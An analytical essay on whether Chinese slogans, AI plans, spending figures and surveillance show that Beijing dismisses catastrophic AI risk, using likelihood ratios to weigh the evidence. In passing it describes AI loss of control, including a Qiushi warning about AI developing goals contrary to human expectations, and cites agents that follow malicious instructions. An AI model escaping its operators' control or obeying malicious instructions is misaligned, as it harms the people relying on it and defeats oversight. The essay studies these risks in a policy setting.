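# Did China's development-first slogans, military-civil fusion, AI spending and surveillance show indifference to catastrophic AI risk?

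## What was the claim about China, and what would count as evidence for it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes deaths or disruption on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. People who take this possibility seriously have proposed compulsory tests for the most capable models, slower development, or a pause. A common American reply to these proposals is that developers in China, the only other country that builds AI of comparable power, will race ahead whatever the danger, so restraint anywhere else is pointless.

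In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often heard: America must slow AI development before someone builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control; America cannot slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't. Many of the people who defended American strategy to him this way first admitted that they weren't experts on China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made a shorter version of the argument in September 2026, when he said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Qi (2026) repeated the remark from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

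This argument depends entirely on the premise that China won't slow down. People tend to support that forecast about conduct with a belief about attitudes, that Chinese leaders are risk-dismissive, meaning they disbelieve catastrophic AI risk or give it no weight in their decisions.

### Andreessen, Wang and "Red Lines"

American talk of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history in the AI policy publication Transformer. That year the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon used the rivalry to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on facial recognition would leave American firms behind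 Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned residents that it would let China take the lead.

The best-known statement came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay of June 6, 2023 that is on the website of his firm, a16z. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, covered it for Fortune the same day. Andreessen discussed five feared consequences of AI and accepted only one, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code, owned and controlled by people, and wants nothing. The danger he considered scariest was that the Chinese Communist Party is developing AI too. He wrote that the Party sees AI as a means of "authoritarian population control, full stop", and intends to spread that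 model abroad through 5G networks, development loans and consumer apps. He concluded that the West should push AI into its economy as fast and hard as it can.

Andreessen did not claim in the essay that Chinese leaders ignore the danger of an AI catastrophe. He thinks the fear of AI takeover is a superstition, so he could hardly have faulted them for ignoring it. He described China as dangerous because it would use AI competently for bad ends. That is a serious reason to want China to lose a race, but it does not indicate how Chinese officials would react to evidence that a model was slipping out of control. The argument still worked. By Andreessen's own account, quoted in Fortune (2023), once China came up, policy conversations in Washington turned to the need for American AI companies to succeed.

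Alexandr Wang made the case to Washington more often than anyone. He founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and sells AI systems to the US military. In a statement to a Senate forum, Wang (2023) described AI as China's Apollo Project, put the Chinese government's AI spending that year at $14.75 billion against an American request of $5.5 billion, and warned that the world was not slowing down. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post with a code linking to a letter that Scale AI published. In the letter, Wang explained how to win "the AI war" and put Chinese government spending on AI implementation and adoption at about ten times the American figure. Three months later, Wang (2025) told a House committee that the Chinese Communist Party had a "master plan" and urged Congress to match and exceed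 the Party's intensity.

Some of these claims are less exact than they sound. The 2023 figures give a ratio of about 2.7, while the letter's tenfold claim covers a narrower kind of spending and has no source. In the House testimony, Wang said that Xi Jinping, the Party's General Secretary and China's president, declared a plan in 2018 to dominate AI by 2030, but his footnote cites the State Council's 2017 plan. Scale also had a commercial interest in these claims, having won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, as Transformer reported, though that does not make them wrong. More importantly, neither the 2023 statement nor the letter mentions whether Chinese leaders fear catastrophe. Wang did ask for $100 million for AI test and evaluation in 2023, and in 2025 he asked the government to develop standards for testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.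 He evidently thought a country could race and take precautions at once, and he gave no reason why Chinese leaders could not think the same.

The fullest account of Chinese motives is a more recent study, *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It starts from the three interests that the Party defines as core and treats as non-negotiable: sovereignty, security and development. The Party also tolerates no independent centre of power, so in Remler's view the usual divisions between party, state, army and private company disappear. A 2017 law requires every organisation and citizen to assist national intelligence work. AI serves all three interests. It lets the state watch 1.4 billion people, speeds military decisions that could matter in a war over Taiwan, and could bring growth. Language models also carry political values, which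 gives the Party a reason to want its own.

Remler then addresses the objection that China regulates AI heavily. Rules from 2022 and 2023 require systems to reflect "socialist core values" and refuse content that subverts state power, and developers must register public-facing products and pass an official assessment. Remler concludes that this apparatus is "not about safety in the Western sense" and exists for political control. The wording of the rules supports much of this. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, agrees about the system's origin but thinks its scope has since widened. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that regulators began by controlling online information and have since used the same tools to introduce labels for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots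 and early safeguards for AI agents.

Remler's account also contains a tension, because a party that cannot tolerate a rival centre of power has an unusually strong motive to fear a machine it cannot control. Remler takes the Party's eagerness to spread AI as a sign of how strong its controls are. If so, the Party is showing confidence, perhaps overconfidence, which calls for different evidence than indifference would. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley came closer to claiming that China dismisses catastrophic AI risk in a 2023 essay that argued from its record with other dangerous technologies.

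### Three claims inside "China does not care"

People who say that China does not care about AI catastrophe may mean that its leaders do not believe in the danger, that they believe in it but put growth and power first, or that they care but cannot or will not restrain firms and officials. These claims lead to different expectations.

If China's leaders simply didn't believe in catastrophic AI risk, authoritative Party texts should ignore or mock the danger, and official talk of AI's risks should be limited to censorship, jobs and foreign pressure. The state should spend little on research into loss of control and require nobody to test for it, and new evidence of dangerous behaviour in AI systems should change none of this. In a milder form of disbelief, the leaders have never given the matter much thought. Sheehan told Transformer that the Party has long asked what a technology can do for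 its economic, political and social goals five years out, and China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Leaders who see AI this way will worry about accidents and misuse but may never ask whether a system could resist its operators. A few good briefings could change that more easily than they could change a considered rejection of the risk.

If China's leaders believe in the danger but rank it below development, warnings should appear in serious venues, backed by research money and some rules, and precautions should give way wherever they would sacrifice much speed or power. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who advises the government, shows that one person can hold both attitudes. He co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, which warned that an AI that kept improving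 itself would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026, that "development is paramount" and that rules should make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. Gao is an adviser, so neither remark settles what the leadership thinks. In 2024 he also called AGI a distant possibility, and someone who thinks a danger is far off can give it lower priority today without thinking it small.

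A government that ranks a danger second can still give it some weight. Plenty of American policy also puts the danger second, as does Speaker Johnson's remark.

If Chinese leaders care about catastrophic AI risk but fail to restrain others, we would expect strict rules with thin enforcement, agencies at odds over who is in charge, and firms releasing models with weak safeguards. Some evidence fits this explanation. Remler cites a US government evaluation in which agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. But a firm might release the same model if its country's leaders disbelieved the danger or ranked safety low, so the figure does little to separate the explanations. Remler's own account also makes it hard to argue that leaders cannot restrain firms. If no Chinese company has the legal basis or political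 space to refuse the Party, then lax safeguards reflect what the Party chose to demand or failed to notice.

These differences matter for the four-step argument. Restraint by other countries would do little to persuade leaders who don't believe in catastrophic AI risk. Leaders who rank safety below power do so partly because they fear falling behind, and that fear should ease if the leading country slows down. If the problem is enforcement, shared testing methods might help more than any treaty.

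China's much-discussed response to a proposed AI slowdown does not separate the three kinds of leader. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier development worldwide with Chinese cooperation. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reported that Beijing was not interested in slowing down on Washington's terms, and quoted an industry analyst who said China sees AI as a core sovereign capability. Leaders of all three kinds would refuse such an offer. Leaders who were badly frightened of AI might also refuse if they suspected that the offer was meant to keep China behind. In a column carried by Jewish World Review, Catherine Thorbecke argued that this suspicion is the hard part, since Chinese officials already take the risks seriously. The response outside government was milder. *What Does China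 Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) described Chinese technology and policy circles as sceptical of a slowdown, much like their American counterparts, but not opposed to it outright.

### Who speaks for China, and in what words

Any reading of Chinese attitudes depends on whose statements are used. The top Party leadership consists of Xi, the Politburo and the larger Central Committee, whose periodic plenums set national policy. The State Council runs the government and issues the national plans, including the 2017 plan and the 2025 AI Plus initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, writes most of the binding rules on AI services and keeps the register of products. The Ministry of Science and Technology has issued ethical principles, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans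 the economy. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Party and has its own reasons to want AI.

These bodies want different things. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that control and growth have been competing imperatives since 2017, and that the balance between them shifts as leaders reassess China's technological strength and economy. Sheehan (2024) writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that several agencies also compete to lead on AI governance. Senior scientists have more influence in these debates than their American peers, and company executives have less. As of 2024, Gao was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI.

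Chinese leaders use fixed slogans to tell a huge bureaucracy which goal comes first, and officials and advisers repeat them to show that their own proposals fit. Repetition is therefore weak evidence of what a speaker privately believes. The rank of the person using a phrase is better evidence, as an example from Sheehan's 2024 article shows. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain always under human control. This was soft law from one ministry and committed nobody above it. In October 2023, Xi used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative, and they became a principle of the top leadership. The rank of the outlet matters too. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could come to threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) noted that Sheehan called this the strongest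 such language in so authoritative an outlet, and that some readers might take it for the journal's own view.

Translation adds another difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and only context shows which one a writer means. It can refer to protection against a model escaping control, protection against hackers, or political security, the Party's term for protecting its own rule and ideology. The Cyberspace Administration's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required providers to complete *anquan* evaluations. Sheehan explains that the regulator mainly wanted to keep politically sensitive material from spreading, but an English reader who sees "safety evaluation" may think of a test for dangerous abilities.

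Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume *anquan* means censorship when it does not. In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum called for an oversight system for AI *anquan*. The call appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety, disaster relief and the control of biological hazards, while a separate section briefly covers AI-generated content. Sheehan infers that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not tell which ones. Remler's warning that Chinese officials leave "AI safety" undefined for foreign audiences is fair. Each use of *anquan* has to be read in context, because no single translation fits them all.

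### Four kinds of evidence and a test for them

Western writers who thought China dismissed AI risk pointed mainly to four things. The first was the development-first slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The second was military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, firms, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the military. The third was the state's large targets for AI, backed by public money. The fourth was the state's use of AI to watch its own population, most intensively in regions with ethnic minorities. Writers often combine these. *China's AI Ambitions and U.S. Competition* (2025), a policy brief by Walker Robinson for the American Foreign Policy Council, combines the 2030 goal, military-civil fusion, research spending and surveillance into one picture of a determined rival. That picture may well be accurate, but whether any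 part of it bears on catastrophic risk is a separate question, which the likelihood ratio can help answer.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the observation if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

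The odds that the claim is true, after an observation, are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio well above 1 supports the claim, a ratio well below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, however striking the observation.

Suppose a diner puts the odds that a restaurant's owner is careless about hygiene at 1 to 4, then learns that the owner is opening a second branch. If 30% of careless owners and 30% of careful ones expand, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. The expansion shows ambition, but it isn't evidence about hygiene. Then the diner sees that the kitchen sink has no soap. If that is true of 40% of careless owners and 2% of careful ones, the ratio is 20 and the odds rise to 5 to 1.

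The ratio depends on which alternative the claim is compared with. An observation may help distinguish leaders who disbelieve the danger from leaders who fear it greatly, but not from leaders who believe in it and rank it low. Observations with a common cause also cannot each count in full. The lease on the second branch, the new staff and the advertisements all come from the same ambition, and a government's slogan about development, its target for AI and the fund to pay for it may be no more independent.

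Strong evidence for the risk-dismissive claim would be an order to laboratories to drop their safety tests, punishment for scientists who warned of losing control of AI, or leaders dismissing the danger in private, where they had nobody to impress. A warning written for foreign visitors is weak evidence of concern, because a government that felt none might issue one anyway. A rule that delays a favoured company's product is stronger evidence, because leaders who gave danger no weight would seldom write it. If the rule also served censorship, however, they might have written it for that reason, and it would be weak evidence too.

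## What does "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" mean in Chinese politics?

The slogan 不发展是最大的不安全 literally means "not developing is the greatest insecurity". Party leaders were using its main ideas long before Beijing began to debate AI catastrophe, first in an argument about market reform and later in Asian diplomacy. A Western reader who first sees the slogan in an article about AI could easily misread it as an official ruling that safety comes second.

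### From Deng Xiaoping to the 2020 plenum

Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms, told officials on a tour of the south in early 1992 that "development is the hard truth" (发展是硬道理). The Soviet Union had collapsed weeks before, and conservatives in the Party feared that markets and foreign investment would bring capitalism with them. Deng thought stagnation was the greater danger, and he warned on the same tour that China was heading for a dead end without economic development and better lives for the people. The slogan linked growth to the Party's survival from the beginning.

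Xi Jinping expressed the idea in terms of security on May 21, 2014, in a speech in Shanghai to a regional security forum that includes Russia and Iran but not the United States. He said that for most Asian countries, development means the greatest security and is the master key to the region's security problems. According to Xinhua's *President Xi addresses CICA summit* (2014), he also called development the foundation of security and security the precondition for development.

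Xi was talking about trade and territory. China had recently placed an oil rig near the Paracel Islands, which Vietnam also claims, and rioters in Vietnam had attacked Chinese businesses. Cohen (2014), in *‘Development is the Key to Peace’*, took the speech to mean that Asian states care about development above all, and that territorial disputes matter little by comparison. Cohen thought Xi probably believed this. If so, Chinese leaders might not have seen how the disputes were hurting their reputation or, more likely, expected the damage to fade. On this reading, their faith in growth went together with a tendency to discount that danger. Cohen inferred this from one dispute, but the inference gives more support than the slogan's wording does to the idea that China dismisses risks.

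Chinese leaders meanwhile settled on a more balanced official formula, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, recounts its history in a 2024 *Qiushi* article, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*. Xi proposed a broad new concept of national security in April 2014, five weeks before the Shanghai speech. In October 2020, a Central Committee plenum wrote the coordination of development and security into the guiding principles of the next five-year plan. The leadership also issued a national security strategy for 2021 to 2025. Chen describes development and security as two wings of one body, and political security as the highest form of national security.

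The formula does not specify how much growth officials should sacrifice for a given gain in security. Ministries that want to restrict a technology cite it, and so do ministries that want to promote the same technology.

### Who has used the slogan about AI?

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, gave a clear early example on March 30, 2023. Elon Musk and a group of AI researchers had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Zhou replied on the social media platform Weibo that he was in the security business but firmly believed that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) and Liu's *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (2023) both reported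 his argument that language models would bring an industrial revolution and make countries more competitive, that Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4, and that it was too early to worry about the risks.

Zhou was a businessman whose company was building its own language model, and he could not commit the government to anything. Two months later, however, Xi chaired a Party meeting that warned of the risks from advances in AI and called for stronger national security measures, according to the Associated Press's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023).

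Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, also used the slogan as the title of an analysis of changes to China's generative AI rules, Singer and Sheehan report. The internet regulator's draft, published in April 2023, required all training data to be true and accurate, among other things. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was milder. The regulator had written the draft mainly to control content, so the changes mostly relaxed censorship to help development, and they didn't weaken any tests for catastrophic risk because Chinese developers had none.

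Sheehan's August 2024 article calls the slogan a long-standing Party phrase that scholars and policy advisers often repeat when they discuss AI policy. Sheehan thought it was one reason catching up with the United States remained a top priority, but he also expected work on safety to grow. Neither he nor Singer names a top leader who has applied the phrase to AI. The closest statement from Xi is his Shanghai speech, which was about something else. The state's binding rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), give development and security equal weight in Article 3 (发展和安全并重).

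### A ranking, or a warning about weakness?

Some readers take the slogan to rank growth above safety, since calling failure to develop the "greatest" threat implies that every other threat, including an AI accident, is smaller. Zhou's post is the best support for this reading because he was answering people who had raised catastrophic risk directly. The open letter asked whether humans should develop minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace them. Zhou put this danger off to a later date rather than dismissing it as fantasy. He said that something beyond human imagination had happened in GPT's evolution, that AI's progress no longer depended on anyone's will, and that China had to catch up.

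The other reading takes the slogan as a warning that falling behind is one of the things that make a country insecure, so it doesn't place development above security. Much of what Chinese scholars write about AI fits this reading. After ChatGPT appeared, the academics Huang and Yao argued in *A Reshaped World?* that leadership in AI would shape the global distribution of power. They feared a world of AI haves and have-nots in which the United States used its lead to maintain its hegemony. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, observes that such pessimism became more common in China after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips. In the same commentary, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University summarises the Chinese position as a need to catch up in advanced technology or again face Western hegemony. Yet he also lists risk management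 as a first priority, particularly where AI threatens the regime.

A December 2024 essay treats slow development as a security risk but rejects putting development first. Its author worked at a research centre with close ties to China's national security authorities. According to a summary in *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, the essay lists developing more slowly than other countries among the national security risks of AI, alongside deepfakes, cyberattacks and social disruption. It calls a policy of "development first, governance later" untenable, accepts that scientific innovations could trigger catastrophes, and recommends measures to keep AI from being used to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It does not explicitly discuss loss of control.

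The weakness reading has better support in the texts. It matches the Shanghai speech, in which Xi described development and security as dependent on each other, and it explains why people who work on national security use the phrase. In practice, the two readings lead to different positions only when a precaution would barely weaken the country. Someone who fears weakness can support a two-week test of a new model because it has so little effect on the country's strength. But a six-month pause while a rival keeps working could weaken the country, and Zhou used the slogan to oppose such a pause. Chinese reactions to Amodei's slowdown proposal followed the same logic. The foreign ministry hit back at his call for Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The experts Qi interviewed said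 that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to were both trying to contain China.

In either reading, "security" usually means the strength of the nation and the Party against rivals. *Anquan* also covers accidents, but the people who use the slogan rarely have them in mind. Xi was talking about regional conflict, and Zhou about productivity and competitiveness. Sheehan found the same pattern in senior leaders' calls, over several years, for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and "controllable". The context suggested that they wanted China to control its own AI without depending on other countries. They do not seem to have been thinking about whether operators could control the technology.

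When Chinese writers mean AI accidents, they say so explicitly. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains Party officials, warns of a "Chernobyl accident" in AI. Weng proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and systems with enough redundancy to survive a fault. These proposals are compatible with the slogan, because someone could believe that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security and still insist on safeguards against accidents.

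### The years when growth lost

Chinese leaders do not always put development first, and between 2020 and 2022 they repeatedly put other goals ahead of growth. Regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days before trading was due to start. They fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in New York. State bodies took board seats at some technology firms. The government also wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars.

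Singer and Sheehan explain this as one phase of a cycle. In their account, Chinese leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. A poor economy pushes them towards growth, and a good one lets them afford control. They divide AI policy since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | How leaders saw China's AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
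| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead, in key areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Fines, investigations, strict rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules, more attention to business |
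| From early 2025 | At the frontier again, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Faster adoption of AI, with some new controls |

The mechanism is clearest in the third period. ChatGPT's release showed that China had fallen behind in AI, at a time when the United States was restricting chip exports, the property market was falling and crowds were protesting against pandemic lockdowns. Leaders accepted some loss of control to help companies catch up. The state's economic planners gained influence over AI policy while the internet regulator lost it, and officials had to assess how new regulations would affect business. Plans for a comprehensive national AI law were delayed.

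The theory fits some periods better than others. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and the economy moved together until 2025, but in the first period growth was steady while leaders thought China was still behind, and policy stayed permissive. Regulators then stopped Ant's offering in November 2020, at the end of a year of very slow growth by Chinese standards. Both cases suggest that perceived technological position mattered more than the economy, though four periods are too few to be sure. The crackdown also had other causes, including Xi's campaign against the concentration of wealth in technology firms and the Party's concern for political control around its hundredth anniversary in 2021.

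The crackdown refutes the simplest claim about China, that its leaders put growth above everything else. It does not show that they would slow AI down to prevent a catastrophe, because they sacrificed growth for the Party's authority, its control of data and competition policy. Singer and Sheehan note that the AI rules of those years dealt with the flow of information, not the safety and ethical questions people were starting to discuss in the West. The crackdown is still relevant to catastrophic risk because it shows that the leadership could stop one of the country's richest companies almost overnight, and bear the cost, once it decided that something important was at stake.

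The cycle may also explain when the slogan is popular. Zhou's post, Zhang's title and Sheehan's observation all date from 2023 and 2024, when Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and Zhou gave China's two-year lag as a reason for not worrying yet. If the slogan expresses fear of being behind, we should hear it less as the gap closes. The evidence since then is mixed. In 2025 the authorities tightened control over DeepSeek, the country's most admired AI company. Officials in its home province reportedly screened its investors, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. But Gao Wen said "development is paramount" in December 2026, when Chinese models were far closer to American ones than in 2023.

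### Brakes and hard truths

Chinese officials also have slogans for caution, and some who far outrank Zhou and Zhang have used them. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang rejected the idea that AI development and safety contradict each other. Ding was the country's senior official for science and technology and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body. He compared AI to a car on a highway, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. He also called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a highly probable but neglected danger, and said that China would not take part in reckless competition.

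Ding compared safety to brakes that let a driver go faster. Even an enthusiast for growth could accept that argument, and it does not show what Ding would do if the only safe course were to stop. He was also speaking to foreigners while Washington was trying to restrict China's access to chips, so he had a diplomatic reason to criticise competition. His use of "gray rhino" is harder to dismiss. Concordia AI points out that senior officials have rarely applied the label to specific risks, and that when they applied it to finance, the government also took concrete action. But Ding applied it to a race between countries, and did not say which accidents the race might cause.

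The most direct reply to Deng's phrase comes from Chen Yixin, a minister. In an April 2026 article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, Chen (2026) credits Xi with the formula "development is a hard truth, and security is also a hard truth" (发展是硬道理、安全也是硬道理). An English version translates "hard truth" as "absolute imperative", which hides the echo of Deng. Chen also calls development the Party's "primary task" and national security its "number one priority", ranking neither below the other. The article plainly contradicts the idea that growth outranks security.

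However, Chen runs an intelligence service, and the threats in his article are those such a service deals with: subversion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockade. In his survey of foreign threats, he writes that technological competition between great powers has reached the stage of "close-quarters combat", and that the war of the United States and Israel against Iran has shown how much AI could change warfare and even human civilisation. A reader could take this as a reason to build military AI faster. Chen's counter-slogan gives security a higher priority but does not extend it to the risk of AI escaping its operators' control, so it is about as weak as evidence of concern as the development slogan is as evidence of indifference. By September 2026 he had published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including the danger to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings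 but rejects US calls to slow development*).

Some people in China put the safety of AI itself first. In February 2026 Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, explained to a commentator of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, why safety should be the top priority in any work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts in English under the motto "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily China Daily's own. Zeng has no more power over policy than Zhou had, and a Western writer who quoted either of them alone would give an equally wrong picture of China.

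### How much can a slogan prove?

The slogan's value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable its use would be under one kind of Chinese leadership than another. If leaders disbelieved in catastrophic AI risk, advisers would almost certainly repeat the slogan in debates about AI, say with a probability of 95%. If leaders believed in the risk but ranked it below national strength, advisers would probably still repeat it, say with a probability of 80%, since the Party had used similar language about other subjects for years. If leaders were so frightened that they wanted to halt frontier work, officials would discourage the slogan, and the probability would be perhaps 20%. These figures are invented, but their order is hard to dispute.

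The slogan is about 1.2 times as likely (0.95 to 0.80) if Chinese leaders disbelieved in catastrophic AI risk as it is if they believed in it but ranked it low. Someone who thought those two explanations equally likely should move only from 50% to about 54% for disbelief. The slogan is 4.75 times as likely if leaders disbelieved in the risk as it is if they wanted to halt AI, a difference worth taking seriously. So it is fair evidence that they were not about to stop building AI, but almost no evidence that they thought AI harmless. Qi, citing Reuters, noted that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise wanted America to stay ahead of China while holding AI labs accountable for what they create.

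A slogan is better evidence about which arguments work inside a political system than about what its leaders privately believe. Zhang could defend softer rules with a phrase that no official would want to oppose. Anyone in Beijing who proposed an expensive safety requirement for AI models would have to show that it did not hold China back, and some good proposals would probably fail for that reason. This harms safety, and would do so even if every leader privately feared a catastrophe.

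We can learn more from changes in official wording than from a stock phrase, because somebody had to decide on the changes. The *Qiushi* warning of November 2026, for instance, described an AI that, after an "intelligence explosion", develops goals at odds with what people expect. Neither the slogan nor Chen's counter-slogan mentions this kind of loss of control, although, as jacquesthibs points out, the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down.

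A speaker's reasons are also more informative than the slogan. Zhou said it was too early to worry because China was about two years from reaching GPT-4's level. His reasoning implies that it would be time to worry by around 2025.

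## What did China's AI plans promise in money and targets, and what did they say about danger?

National plans should be better evidence than slogans of what Chinese leaders want, because they guide where ministries, provinces and banks put their effort. Western writers, including Alexandr Wang, have cited the 2017 plan as such evidence, usually pointing to its aim of leading the world by 2030 and to some very large sums of money. The plan does include that aim, but the sums are not government spending.

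### Three steps to 2030

The State Council released the plan on July 20, 2017, and an English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), followed within two weeks. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic development, and aimed to build a first-mover advantage for China. It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. It set three steps, each with a goal for China's standing in AI, a target size for the industry and a stage in writing rules for AI.

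| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
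| 2030 | World-leading overall; the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

The yuan figures measure the size of an industry. If a private company in Shenzhen sells 10 million yuan of speech-recognition software to a private hospital, China comes 10 million yuan closer to the target even though the government has spent nothing. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017), correctly described the 2025 target as output of more than 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year. At the same exchange rate, the 2030 target for the core industry was a little under $150 billion.

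The plan's funding section contains no budget. Officials were to use existing public funds and attract angel investors, venture capital and money from the financial markets, with the market playing the dominant role. The plan therefore shows how large an industry the State Council hoped for but gives very little indication of how much it was willing to spend.

### How $70 billion became Chinese government spending

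In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, then the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, told an Air Force Association breakfast that total spending on AI systems in China was $12 billion in 2017 and that she expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2018). That implies growth of about 80% a year. She also said that China wanted a domestic industry with $150 billion "in cash". This figure looks like the plan's target of 1 trillion yuan, converted into dollars and mistaken for cash.

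Jamieson did not say that the $70 billion was public money or for research, and she gave no method. In July 2019 two commentators in The Hill nevertheless compared the figure with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research and development (R&D) in 2020. That set everything a country might spend on AI against the research budget of one government department. MIT Technology Review described a number that circulated in Washington as a projection of what the Chinese government would spend, and called its origin something of a mystery.

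In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated what the government actually spent. No Chinese budget has a line for AI, so they took published totals for 2018 and multiplied each one by an estimate of AI's share.

For basic research, Acharya and Arnold looked at grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the largest funder of such work. A keyword search found 1,268 grants related to AI, worth 3.1% of the money. The foundation's own accounts for its main programme put AI's share at 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included. For applied research and development, they read 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programs, which contained 594 projects. Of these, 22 counted as AI under a strict definition and 85 under a broad one that included robotics and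 anything "smart". Assuming that the projects within each programme received equal shares of its money, AI received about 3% of the funds under the strict definition and 13% under the broad one. They cut the upper figure to 10% because many of the extra projects probably spent their money on hardware.

Spending on military research was much harder to estimate. The finance ministry's total for science and technology included 308.8 billion yuan that it did not assign to any purpose. Acharya and Arnold supposed that all of this might be military, that about 60% of it was R&D, and that the armed forces devoted roughly the same share to AI as civilian agencies did.

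| Kind of research | Spending in 2018 | Assumed AI share | Estimated AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 billion yuan | 1 to 3% | 0.65 to 2 billion yuan |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3 to 10% | 11 to 37 billion yuan |
| Military | Up to 185 billion yuan | 1 to 10% | 1.8 to 19 billion yuan |
| Total | | | 13.5 to 57.5 billion yuan ($2.0 to $8.4 billion) |

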